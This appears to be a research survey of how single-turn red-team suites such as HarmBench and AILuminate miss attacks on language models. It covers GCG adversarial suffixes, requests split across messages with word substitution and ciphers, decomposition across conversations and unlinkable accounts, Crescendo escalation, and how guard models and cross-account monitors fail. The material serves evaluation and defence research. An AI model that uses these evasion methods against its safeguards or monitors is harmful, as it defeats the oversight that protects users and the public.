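# What single-turn red-team suites miss: multi-turn, context-dependent and encoded attacks on language models

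## What a single-turn red-team suite measures

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from the text so far. Companies that release these models to the public also train them to refuse some requests, such as those for malware or help with fraud, but this training doesn't always work. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. Red teaming means deliberately looking for jailbreaks so that the developer can address them before others use them.

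People first red-teamed language models by hand, and still do. Manual red-teaming is slow, and *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) argued that it cannot cover the range of inputs a public model will meet. The paper introduced an automated red-team suite, which runs a fixed set of harmful requests and attack methods against a model and applies a scoring rule to the responses. The result is a percentage, the attack success rate (ASR), that anyone can use to rank models.

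Many of the best-known suites are single-turn, meaning that they send the model one plain-text message and get one reply. Actual chatbot users write several messages and refer back to earlier ones. They can also disguise a request in base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits) or in lookalike letters from another alphabet. A model that does well on the suite may therefore do badly with such users. To interpret the evidence on how often that happens, readers need to know what the suite's percentage counts.

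### From request to score

A suite has four parts: behaviours, attack methods, a target model and a judge. A behaviour is one harmful outcome that the suite tests for. An attack method turns the behaviour into test cases, the messages sent to the target. The judge is the model, rule or person that decides from the target's reply whether the attack succeeded.

As a harmless example, suppose a bookshop has trained its chatbot never to give away the ending of a new detective novel. The behaviour being tested is "name the murderer". The simplest attack method sends those words unchanged. Another adds a claim that the user is the novel's proofreader and needs the name to check a page. The chatbot answers each message. The judge then gets the behaviour description and the reply, and returns 1 if the reply names a murderer or 0 if the chatbot declines or changes the subject. If only the proofreader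 request works, the attack success rate (ASR) is 0% for the first method and 100% for the second.

HarmBench follows the same steps on a larger scale. With M for the target model, J for the judge, y for the behaviour and x₁, x₂ and so on for the N test cases that a method has produced, the score is

ASR = (1/N) · Σ J(M(xᵢ), y)

or the share of test cases that worked. The unit matters. A suite could equally count behaviours, and treat a behaviour as obtained when any one of ten test cases works; one hit in ten would then give 100% instead of 10%.

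The 2024 release has 510 behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that come with an image. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 condense the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary, which they used as a guide to write the behaviours by hand. They removed or altered requests that many people would make for good reasons. Encryption code, for example, is useful to security engineers as well as ransomware authors, so a model that writes it has not obviously failed. Of the 400 text behaviours, 200 are self-contained requests (labelled "standard"), 100 ask for copyrighted text, and 100 come with background material (labelled "contextual").

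For everything except copyright, the judge is a language model, Llama 2 13B, which Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned on verdicts from GPT-4. On 600 replies that people had labelled, it agreed with them 93.2% of the time, compared with 88.4% for a GPT-4 judge from earlier work and 69.9% for the older method of searching replies for stock phrases of refusal. The judge counts a clear attempt as a success even when the content is wrong. In the bookshop example, a chatbot that confidently names the wrong character has still failed. Mazeika and colleagues chose this standard so that a model would get no credit for incompetence, but it means that ASR does not measure how useful a reply would be to an attacker. Their criteria also require a reply in English, or one that an English speaker can easily recognise as a success, which is sensible for plain text but awkward when replies are encoded.

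### Adversarial strings

HarmBench's baseline attack is the direct request, which sends the behaviour's description unchanged. "Human Jailbreaks" pastes that description into templates that internet users had shared. In PAIR and TAP, a second language model writes a message, reads the reply and revises the message. This makes the attacker adaptive, meaning that it chooses each message after reading the last reply, but HarmBench still scores only a single message and a single reply.

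Seven of the sixteen methods for text instead append to the request a string of characters, often gibberish to a human reader, that a search procedure has tuned to make refusal unlikely. Researchers had tried such searches before without reliable success against safety-trained models. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) got them to work in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, and many of today's automated tests derive from their method.

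Their method leaves the user's request untouched and only adds a suffix. The search has a modest aim. Nobody has to specify the harmful text in advance; the procedure looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to open its reply with a phrase of agreement, on the theory that a model which has begun to agree will usually carry on. If q is the request, s the suffix and a the opening phrase, the search tries to minimise

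L(s) = −log p(a | q + s)

so that a small L means a likely agreement. Text comes in discrete units (tokens, roughly word pieces), and a suffix cannot slide gradually towards a lower L the way a number can. The search procedure, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, gets round this in a loop. It uses the model's internal gradients to estimate, for every position in the suffix, which replacement tokens would help most. It then tries a random batch of these replacements, keeps the best single swap and starts again.

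Computing the gradients requires the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems. Zou and colleagues therefore searched for one suffix that worked on many requests and several open models, and found that the result often worked on closed models too. Their method obtained 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from the open model Vicuna. The transferred attacks reached success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude. Such suffixes are well suited to a test suite because anyone can store them, attach them to a list of requests and reuse them on later models. They also limit the suite to single-message tests, because the search optimises the suffix only for the reply to the message that contains it.

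### Background text in the same message

HarmBench's contextual behaviours are the part of the suite closest to a conversation. Each pairs some background with a request that refers to it. In the bookshop example, this would be a message that pastes in three chapters of the novel and asks which character they point to. Mazeika and colleagues wanted behaviours that users could not already accomplish with a search engine. With ten minutes of Google searching, one team member could satisfy half of a sample of 20 behaviours from AdvBench, the older set that Zou and colleagues had used, but none of 20 contextual ones.

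Attacks succeeded more often on the contextual behaviours. The table shows ASR as a percentage of test cases for a few of the models that Mazeika and colleagues tested. These models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the figures illustrate the method but are not a guide to current systems.

| Model | Direct request, standard | Direct request, contextual | Transferred suffix, standard | Transferred suffix, contextual |
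|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0 | 3.0 | 16.8 | 43.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 21.5 | 52.0 | 83.7 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 10.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 47.5 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| Mean of 29 models | 23.9 | 46.2 | 48.0 | 55.0 |

According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), placing harmful intent in a realistic context substantially increases jailbreak success. HarmBench's figures are consistent with this but don't prove it, because its contextual behaviours are different requests from its standard ones, and models may be more likely to comply with them even without the context. A clean test would give models the same request with and without its context.

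In a single-turn test, the attacker writes all the background and sends it in one message, before the model has said anything. The test therefore doesn't measure how the model treats its own earlier replies, or whether it notices where a series of questions is heading.

### The difference in symbols

A chat model's reply is a random draw that depends on the newest message and on the conversation history, which is all the earlier messages and replies that the model reads before it answers. (Standing instructions from the developer play a part too, and can stay the same throughout.) A single-turn test draws a reply r to a request q while the history is empty:

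r ~ M(· | q, ∅)

At turn t of a conversation, the model draws

rₜ ~ M(· | qₜ, Hₜ₋₁), with Hₜ₋₁ = (q₁, r₁, …, qₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

An encoded test keeps the empty history and swaps the request for a transformed version of it:

r ~ M(· | f(q), ∅)

For example, f could move every letter one place along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "dbu". An attacker can also combine the two methods by sending f(qₜ) after a history.

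The single-turn test is the special case where t = 1 and f changes nothing. Adding more requests covers more values of q, but the history stays empty, so the test cannot find a jailbreak that works only after the model has given a particular first answer.

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a suite of multi-turn attacks, distinguishes single-turn from multi-turn attacks in much the same way. The attacker turns a harmful intent into one prompt in a single-turn attack and into a sequence of prompts in a multi-turn attack. In this suite, a generator model writes the whole sequence beforehand. An adaptive attacker instead picks qₜ after reading rₜ₋₁, so the list of test cases does not exist until the test is under way. The number of possible conversations also grows quickly with each turn. If an attacker has ten sensible messages to choose from at each turn and the model has three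 kinds of reply, five turns allow 30⁵ conversations, or about 24 million, and a fixed suite can try only a tiny fraction of them.

### What a low rate supports

Suppose a suite sends 300 test cases and none of them works. The true success rate p for inputs of that kind need not be zero. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no success at all is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

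(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

The solution is p = 0.0099, just under 1%. Statisticians approximate this with the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at about 3/n after n tests without a success. The rule works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

The requests in a red-team suite are unlikely to be independent. Three hundred requests in one template are closer to one test than to three hundred, because a model whose safety training happens to cover that template will refuse them all. The behaviours aren't a random sample either, since a small team picked them. And the 1% is an average, so there could be one behaviour in a hundred for which the model complies every time.

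The more serious restriction is that the bound holds only for the kind of input sampled. In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues put the 200 standard behaviours to Llama 2 7B Chat as direct requests, and none succeeded. By the rule of three, the upper bound is 1.5%. GCG suffixes tuned on that model reached a 34.5% success rate on the same behaviours with the same judge. The first result was a good measurement of direct requests, but it would have badly misled anyone who took it for the model's resistance to attack in general.

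Replacing q by f(q), or an empty history by a full one, likewise changes the input, so the bound does not carry over. Only a test can show whether the model refuses those inputs just as reliably. In an early result, Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, reports that people who attacked over several turns exceeded 70% ASR on HarmBench behaviours, against defences with single-digit rates under automated single-turn attacks. The comparison does not isolate the effect of conversation, because the multi-turn attacks were also run by people rather than scripts.

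A low ASR is still useful to a developer. If the rate falls from 20% to 2% between two versions of a model on identical test cases, the newer version resists those inputs better. A high ASR is stronger evidence than a low one, because a single genuine success proves that a weakness exists, while even many failed attacks don't show how the model handles untried inputs. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the AILuminate benchmark, warns that a good performance means "simply that we have not identified critical safety weaknesses".

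### Why suites took this form

Comparability was the main attraction. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated red teaming, and found that merely changing how many tokens the target generates could shift ASR by up to 30% under the older scoring rules. HarmBench fixes that number at 512. It also has the target pick the most probable token every time, so that a test case always gets the same reply. (Commercial chatbots usually draw at random, and a user who asks again may get a different answer.)

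An adaptive attacker makes models harder to compare. A one-word difference in the first reply can change the attacker's second message, and from then on the two models are being tested on different prompts. Judging is also harder, because the judge has to read the whole exchange and decide whether several innocent-looking answers add up to something harmful.

Computing time explains the use of single-turn tests less well than it seems to. GCG took about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre processor, to make one test case for a model with 7 billion parameters, or about 133 hours for 400 behaviours. Many conversations would take less computing time. But a suffix that transfers to other models only has to be found once, after which each test takes one message, while an adaptive attacker has to start again with every new target.

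AILuminate is the most developed suite of this kind. Version 1.0, described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), uses 12,000 confidential prompts for official grading, 1,000 in each of 12 hazard categories, and a practice set of the same size. A panel of judge models labels each reply as violating or not. The percentage of violating replies sets one of five grades, which a buyer with no technical training can read. "Good" means a rate between half and one and a half times that of a reference system, and "Excellent" means a rate of 0.1% or less. By the rule of three, a model with no violations on the 1,000 prompts in one category has a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on its true violation rate, so that result cannot establish that the model meets the standard for "Excellent" in that category.

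### The limits that HarmBench and AILuminate state

Ghosh and colleagues say that version 1.0 omits hazards that emerge in extended dialogue, risks that depend on context, and the cumulative effect of repeated interactions. Its prompts represent a naive user and one with a basic grasp of how to mislead a model, but not an expert who adapts to the replies. Ghosh and colleagues expect that such an expert would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe answers. In a pilot study by the company PRISM Eval, the effectiveness of its prompts rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of optimisation, which is consistent with that expectation. The analysis was preliminary, and it concerns adaptive search, which an attacker can carry out with single messages as well as in a conversation.

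They also name judging error as the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. The panel is set to miss few violations, so it probably labels too many harmless replies as unsafe. The reference system's score has the same bias, which reduces the effect on the grades.

HarmBench's large comparison tests the models' own refusals and mostly leaves out external safeguards such as guard models, the separate classifiers that screen messages or replies for harmful content. Mazeika and colleagues explain that a fair test of a filter needs attacks adapted to it, because otherwise nobody can tell a robust filter from one that has not been seriously attacked. Claude and Gemini are exceptions because the team could not switch off the filters in those services, so the scores for these models reflect both refusal and filtering.

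Later descriptions of AILuminate and HarmBench show the same scope. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* defines a test in version 1.1 as one human prompt and one machine response. This matches MLCommons' description of version 1.0, which excludes hazards that require a longer context or repeated interactions. The 2026 systematic review lists the same four kinds of behaviour for HarmBench as the original paper, with none for conversations. Song and colleagues still counted it among the single-turn sets in May 2026. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) object in *Guarding the Guardrails* that researchers assess existing defences only on single-turn prompts. That claim is too strong now that suites like MultiBreak exist, but it is still a fair description of testing with AILuminate and HarmBench.

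## Requests split across several messages

An attacker can split a harmful request into several messages that each look harmless alone. A single-turn suite doesn't test for this, and a filter that screens each message separately may let all of them through.

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) explain the method in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* with a harmless goal, "write an academic paper". The attacker replaces the words that reveal the goal with unrelated ones, so that "build" stands for "write", "interesting" for "academic" and "birdhouse" for "paper". In the first message, the attacker says that a list of substitutions will follow, then gives one pair in each of the next three. In the last message, the attacker tells the model to swap the original words back into "build an interesting birdhouse", follow the resulting instruction, and begin with the step "Choose a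 topic".

Suppose a chatbot's owner bans help with academic papers and enforces the ban with a guard model that reads each user message separately. A user says in one message that "birdhouse" means "paper", then asks for help with a birdhouse in the next. Neither message breaks the ban on its own, but the chatbot has the whole conversation and can work out the actual request.

In symbols, let s be the suspicion score that the guard model gives a text, and θ the score at which it blocks. The split request q₁, …, qₖ gets through if

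s(qᵢ) < θ for every i, even though s(q₁, …, qₖ) ≥ θ

The owner could lower the threshold θ until some part of the request triggers a block, but the guard model would then also block people who send similar messages for ordinary reasons. A better single-message classifier would not help much, because the relevant information is in the other messages.

Unlike the birdhouse example, a real attack has to include harmful words in its word list, one per message, and a strict guard model may flag any of them.

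### The same request in one message and in several

To test whether splitting a request matters in itself, Gibbs and colleagues sent the same content as a single message and as several consecutive messages. They took their goals from the older AdvBench set and had a language model, Mixtral-8x7b, pick the words to replace. A script then put the pieces into a fixed template. Some prompts also asked for the reply in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places.

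The team generated 4,136 prompts this way, then tested 382 of them and labelled the replies by hand for whether the model had attempted the harmful task and whether it had understood the request. Prompts without any word substitution had almost never worked in early trials, so the experiment covers only split requests that were also disguised by word substitution.

The eight targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and two sizes of Llama 3. All date from the first half of 2024, so the scores don't describe current models.

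On average, attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time when sent as one message and 24.1% when split across several. When the model understood the request, the rates were 28.7% for one message and 36.1% for several.

The first pair of figures are averages, so they don't show whether the same prompts succeeded in both formats, or whether testing one format is enough. Suppose that ten prompts out of 40 work as single messages and ten work as conversations. Both rates are 25% whether these are the same ten prompts or 20 different ones, but if they are different, a single-turn test finds only half of the attacks that work.

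Gibbs and colleagues counted how many of the successful attacks on each model worked in only one format. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only as a conversation, so a single-turn test would have missed them, and 8.3% worked only as a single message. For GPT-3.5, 33.3% worked only as a single message, and none worked only as a conversation.

These percentages come from few cases. The 382 prompts were spread over eight models, so each model got about 48, and most attacks failed. The Opus figures match five prompts and one prompt out of 12, or ten and two out of 24. If the format made no difference, six prompts that succeeded in only one format would still split five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time, and twelve would split ten to two or more unevenly about 4% of the time. Each prompt also ran only once in each format. Replies vary at random, so some prompts would succeed on one run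 and fail on another even if the format stayed the same. A success in only one format is therefore weak evidence that the format matters. An uneven split between the formats is better evidence, though for Opus it is suggestive at most.

Poor comprehension explains part of the GPT-3.5 result. The model understood only 25.0% of the single-message attacks and 16.7% of the split ones, compared with 93.5% and 87.1% for Opus. A model can look safe simply because it loses track of the word list and so cannot carry out the hidden request. Gibbs and colleagues therefore also looked only at prompts that a model had understood in both formats. Among these, the great majority of attacks that succeeded in just one format were multi-turn. They infer that split requests may be harder to defend against once a model can follow them. That is plausible, but they counted every refusal as understanding, even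 if the model refused because the format looked odd.

Most of the gap also comes from the prompts that asked for an enciphered reply. When the model understood the request, these prompts succeeded 38.6% of the time as one message and 54.1% when split across several. Without the reply cipher, the rates were 22.9% and 26.7%. In this experiment, splitting a request added little unless the attacker also asked for an enciphered reply.

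### Guard models with and without the conversation history

The same team tested the attacks against two guards: NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, and the team's own classifier. Both use a language model to make the decision, and the team tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in that role. The guard model received either the newest message alone or that message with the conversation so far, and an attack counted as blocked if the guard flagged any message in it. To measure false alarms, the team used two sets of harmless prompts in the same coded format. Prompts in the second set contained alarming words, as in a question about preventing domestic abuse.

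| Guard model | Split attacks missed, newest message only | Split attacks missed, with history | Single-message attacks missed | False alarms, harmless | False alarms, harmless with alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo, GPT-3.5 | 45.5% | 62.2% | 50.0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| NeMo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 51.8% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Team's own, GPT-3.5 | 5.2% | 17.5% | 27.2% | 6.4% | 77.1% |
| Team's own, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 35.7% |

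With GPT-3.5, both guards missed more attacks when they were given the earlier messages. This is surprising, because the history allows a guard model to piece the request together. Extra text is evidently of little use to a classifier that can't interpret it. The GPT-4 versions blocked every split attack with or without the history.

The perfect scores don't show how often the guards block harmless prompts. NeMo with GPT-4 blocked 96.1% of the entirely harmless prompts, so it hardly distinguished them from harmful ones. It is instructed to block garbled language, which includes coded sentences whether or not they are harmful. The team's own guard with GPT-4 blocked only 2.1% of the entirely harmless prompts, but it still blocked more than a third of the harmless prompts that contained alarming words.

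The counting rule also favours the guard. A guard has twelve chances to flag something in a twelve-message conversation, so one that flagged 10% of messages at random would block 1 − 0.9¹² = 72% of such conversations. This may be why the GPT-4 guards stopped every split attack but missed 51.8% and 14.1% of the attacks sent as one message. Gibbs and colleagues suspect that both systems often react to harmful-seeming words without assessing the request. The word list supplies such words, but an attacker who splits a request differently need not include any.

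### Splitting the work across conversations

In the birdhouse attack, the target model has to assemble the request, so all the pieces must arrive in one conversation. In a decomposition attack, the attacker instead divides the task itself into questions, gets an ordinary answer to each, and combines the answers elsewhere.

The bookshop chatbot must never name the murderer. Three customers, in separate conversations, might ask it which characters stayed at the house on the night of the storm, who had a key to the study, and who is left-handed. A reader halfway through the book might ask any of these questions, but somebody who collects all three answers may know the murderer without anyone having asked for the name. Unlike in gradual escalation, the attacker doesn't lead the model towards the answer over a conversation. Each conversation contains one innocent question, so a guard model that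 reads the whole conversation has no more evidence of an attack than one that reads only the question.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measures how well splitting a request works. The attacker has a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model writes the sub-questions, the strong one answers them, and the weak one combines the answers. A fair test needs questions that the weak model gets wrong and the strong model refuses. The team filtered 4,800 generated candidates down to 50 multiple-choice questions in biology, along with some in cybersecurity.

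On the biology questions, with a budget of twelve calls per question, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly, because it refused almost everything. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7%. Splitting raised it to 45.3%, and to 50.6% after the team trained the weak model to write better sub-questions. Splitting had no such advantage against more permissive models. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reached 82.0%, compared with 88.7% for the best jailbreaks. Splitting also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions that the model would answer anyway, which suggests that the gain on refused questions doesn't come from the extra computation. The set is small, at fifty questions, and an answer counted as right if it matched the one on which several strong models agreed.

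Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, applied the test to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as databases and file stores. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks. GPT-4o divided each task into three to nine subtasks, with an average of six. The agent received the subtasks one at a time, and the team cleared the conversation history between them, as if each came from a different account. Only changes to files and databases carried over. An attack counted as successful if the final state passed every check for that task.

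Six of the seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the tasks when given them whole. When given the tasks in pieces, they refused some part of only 5.5% to 16.6%, and their success rates rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. Most of the remaining failures were tool-use errors unrelated to safety.

When three guard models read the subtasks one at a time, they labelled about 97% of them harmless. If a guard model's verdicts were independent, it would pass all six parts of an average task about 83% of the time (0.97⁶) and flag at least one part the other 17%.

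DecompBench's success rates are probably higher after splitting both because agents refuse less often and because smaller steps are easier to carry out. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused 23.8% of the whole tasks and completed 15.7%, about a fifth of those it did not refuse. After splitting, it refused 1.8% and completed 32.0%, about a third of those it did not refuse.

### Monitors that track requests over time

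Several teams have built monitors that look beyond the newest message. The simplest kind reads one conversation from the start. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests such monitors on 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless counterparts. It reports the AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful conversation higher than a random harmless one; guessing gives 0.5. A monitor that read only the agent's latest message reached 0.904, and one that read the whole conversation reached 0.960. With false alarms on up to 10% of harmless conversations, the first caught 78.4% of the harmful ones and the second caught 95.6%.

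The first monitor probably does so well because it reads the agent's messages and not the user's. The agent writes each message with access to the whole conversation, so when it acts on the harmful goal, a single message may reveal it.

A 10% false-alarm rate is high, though. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, the better monitor would raise over 100 false alarms for each real one. Pramod and colleagues also checked the timing, giving credit only if the first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. The monitor that read everything met this standard in 16.6% of harmful conversations, and the best monitor in 49.5%. Most of the other flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. Blocking the conversation that early stops the attack, but it relies on evidence that an innocent user might equally have produced. The conversations are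 also synthetic, since one model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agent's messages and simulated the tools.

If the attacker opens a new conversation for each question, the monitor has to track the user across conversations. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues first tested a guard model, Llama Guard 3 8B, on separate prompts. Its AUC was 0.60 for distinguishing sub-questions of the refused biology questions from sub-questions of permitted ones, compared with 0.71 for ordinary jailbreak prompts. Training on examples of the attack raised the 0.60 to 0.76. The team then kept a list of each user's most suspicious prompts, up to 30 out of as many as 400, and had a model judge the list as a whole. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86.

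A list of the most suspicious prompts works better than a list of the most recent ones, because an attacker can send harmless questions until the harmful ones drop out of a recent list. Even so, Brown and colleagues found that mixing in many harmless questions increased false alarms for every classifier they tried. The method also depends on the attacker staying with one account.

When an attacker splits a request across several accounts, the monitor must compare users with one another. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack in which one model coordinates agents in separate accounts, each with what looks like an ordinary engineering job. A standard monitor, which reads one transcript at a time, caught essentially all attacks split within a single conversation but only 20% of those spread across accounts. Anthropic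 has reported a real espionage campaign that split its work in a similar way.

The team's new monitor groups similar transcripts from all accounts as they arrive. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the relevant transcripts together. In a second test, the team hid the attacks in harmless traffic and counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. With ten harmless conversations to every harmful one, the new monitor caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of campaigns, at false-alarm rates of 2.35% to 3.09%. The standard monitor caught 75.0% at 2.72%. With a hundred to one, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the standard monitor 55%, both at a false-alarm rate of 1.47%. The improvement is moderate. Both monitors also caught a smaller share of campaigns as harmless traffic grew, and a large provider's traffic probably contains far less than 1%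 misuse.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no account information. Its filter compares each request with earlier requests from all users and looks for fragments that serve the same harmful purpose, even when they share little wording. A second comparison, based on topic similarity, protects innocent users who ask about related things. The team assembled 3.62 million requests, including the fragments of 8,681 harmful goals. On goals absent from its training data, TwinGate detected more than 76% with a false-alarm rate below 0.2%.

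### Accounts that nobody can link

Later in 2026, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by another team with the same lead author, gave reasons to doubt that such results would survive a determined attacker. Suppose three new accounts each ask the bookshop chatbot one of the three questions. The accounts may belong to one person who will combine the answers, or to three strangers. The provider's records are identical in both cases, so any rule based on those records must treat the two cases alike. Analysing the chatbot's answers or internal activity doesn't help, because these too depend only on the requests.

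The provider can still stop the attack if it blocks one necessary question, but then it also turns away the innocent customers who ask that question. Let D be the number of innocent requests that it would have to refuse in order to stop every attack in this way, and B the number that it is willing to refuse. If the attacker gets one attempt and nothing sets the attacker's accounts apart from the customers', the lowest success rate that any defence can guarantee is

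ASR = max(0, 1 − B/D)

Sun, Zhao and colleagues built 91 programming tasks that together need 365 different pieces of code. Assuming one innocent request for each piece, a provider would have to refuse 91 of those 365 requests, or 24.9%, to stop every task. If it refused at most 1%, the attacker would still succeed 96% of the time.

If innocent requests come from regular customers and the attacker's come from new accounts, the provider can block newcomers while refusing few of the innocent ones. That advantage disappears when attackers can retry, because they learn from every block what to change, while the provider never learns whether the block was right. In one experiment, attackers who learned only from which requests got through succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for attackers who kept to one approach.

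The team also tested ten defences, including TwinGate and a version of the monitor that groups transcripts across accounts, on 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces of code. Each defence was allowed to refuse at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task new to the defences, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time within two.

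This is compatible with the gains from grouping transcripts. The harmless traffic in that work was general coding and web conversation, where few people would have asked for what the attackers wanted, so similarity between requests was a useful clue. Sun and colleagues removed that clue by pairing every attack request with at least ten innocent requests for the same thing. Real traffic presumably falls between these two cases and varies by subject, but they make no claim about where it falls. For subjects where many people have innocent reasons to ask, they conclude that a provider needs something beyond its request records, such as verified identities, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over what customers do with the answers.

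## Attacks that build on earlier conversation

A model may refuse a request in the first message of a conversation and grant it in the fifth. Suppose a customer asks the bookshop chatbot which clues in the detective novel most readers overlook, and it lists four. The customer asks what a good detective would make of the third clue, gets an answer, and then writes "Now turn that into the detective's closing speech". The customer is now asking for the ending, which the chatbot must not give away. A single-turn suite can't include this last message, because "that" refers to a reply the chatbot gives only during the conversation.

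Here the model writes most of the revealing text and the attacker only refers back to it, whereas in the birdhouse attack the attacker wrote every piece of the hidden request. An attacker can also fake the earlier conversation, either by writing false replies into the history or by filling a long input with examples of a model complying.

### Gradual escalation

In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) describe a gradual attack they call Crescendo. The attacker opens with a general question about the target subject, then builds each later message on the model's last reply and asks for slightly more. Russinovich et al. compare this to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The attacker needs only an ordinary chat service that keeps the conversation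 history.

The team measured how much the earlier messages matter using a mild target, getting Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph with a swear word in it. Message A was a request for a short history of English swearing, message B for a short history of the swear word, and message C for a paragraph using that word, referred to as "it". Llama 2 usually begins a refusal with "I" and an agreement with "Sure", so the team used the probability of "Sure" as the first word to estimate how likely the model was to agree.

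| Messages sent | Chance of agreement to the last one |
|---|---|
| B | 36.2% |
| A, B | 99.99% |
| B, C | 17.3% |
| A, B, C | 99.9% |
| A, B, then C with the word spelled out | under 1% |

Message C has the same wording in both cases, but the chance of agreement rises from 17.3% after B alone to 99.9% after A and B. A suite that sends only single messages would miss this. Spelling out the omitted word brought the chance back below 1%, even with both earlier messages in place. The history evidently let the attacker avoid the word that triggers refusals, but didn't switch the refusals off. This is one example on one old model, and a reply that begins with "Sure" may not go on to give the attacker what they wanted.

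The team also gave Llama 2 its own reply to message B one sentence at a time, followed by message C. The chance of agreement generally rose with each sentence, except where a sentence mentioned that the word was controversial. Removing the most influential sentence made little difference to the final result, so the effect seems to come from the accumulated text rather than any one phrase.

Crescendomation, the team's automated version of Crescendo, has GPT-4 write each message after reading the last reply, for up to ten rounds. If the target refuses, the program deletes the refused exchange from the target's history, keeps it in the attacker's, and tries a different wording, up to ten times. On 50 requests from AdvBench, 56.2% of runs against GPT-4 succeeded, and 98% of the requests succeeded in at least one of ten runs. These figures depend heavily on how many attempts are allowed, and *Reject,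 Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower rates for Crescendo when every method gets the same number of queries. Implementations also differ, and the one in *PsychoPass* (2026) allows eight turns and only two deletions.

Crescendomation sometimes succeeded with a single message. Russinovich and colleagues list the fewest turns it took for each of 15 tasks on five models. It succeeded at least once in 72 of the 75 task-model combinations, and in 13 of those its quickest success took one message. A single-turn suite with a good enough prompt writer could have found those 13 successes.

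The team then took messages that had worked on one model and replayed them against another. The replayed messages still worked some of the time on most tasks, but less often than a fresh attack, and they almost never worked on two tasks. Some of them referred to things that the new target had never written. A suite built from stored conversations has the same problem, so its attack success rate probably understates what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

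### What the history changes inside the model

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked for the effect in the model's internal activity. They used Llama 3 8B and a version with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal activity when it begins to produce harmful text. They took five successful Crescendo conversations, kept the wording of the final harmful reply fixed, and varied only how many of the preceding exchanges the model read before it.

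A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, then labelled each token of that reply as harmful or harmless. The team had trained it on ordinary single-message exchanges, where it was over 99% accurate. If the conversation has n exchanges and rₙ is the final reply, the quantity of interest is

h(k) = share of tokens in rₙ labelled harmful when the model reads the last k exchanges

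h(k) tended to fall as k increased, usually most sharply between k = 1 and k = 2. The reply was the same each time, so the difference had to come from the history. Replacing the history with a blunt statement of the goal raised h again.

This would explain why circuit breakers do poorly against escalation. If the internal activity during the final reply resembles that of a harmless exchange, it won't trigger the defence. Circuit breakers were trained on single exchanges, and they cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8% on average. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks 20 times on each of ten harmful goals. The attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against the circuit-breaker model and 64.2% of the time against ordinary Llama 3 8B.

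However, this explanation is based on only five conversations, all written by hand. The probe was also trained only on single exchanges, so it may be responding to some other difference between those and a long conversation rather than to harmfulness.

### History that the user supplies

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the model wrote the earlier replies. They pasted each conversation, including the model's replies, into one long user message. The probe's results hardly changed, and the model generally still complied. When they prevented the model from using its earlier replies, h rose clearly in some conversations and barely moved in others. The content of the history seems to matter more than who wrote it.

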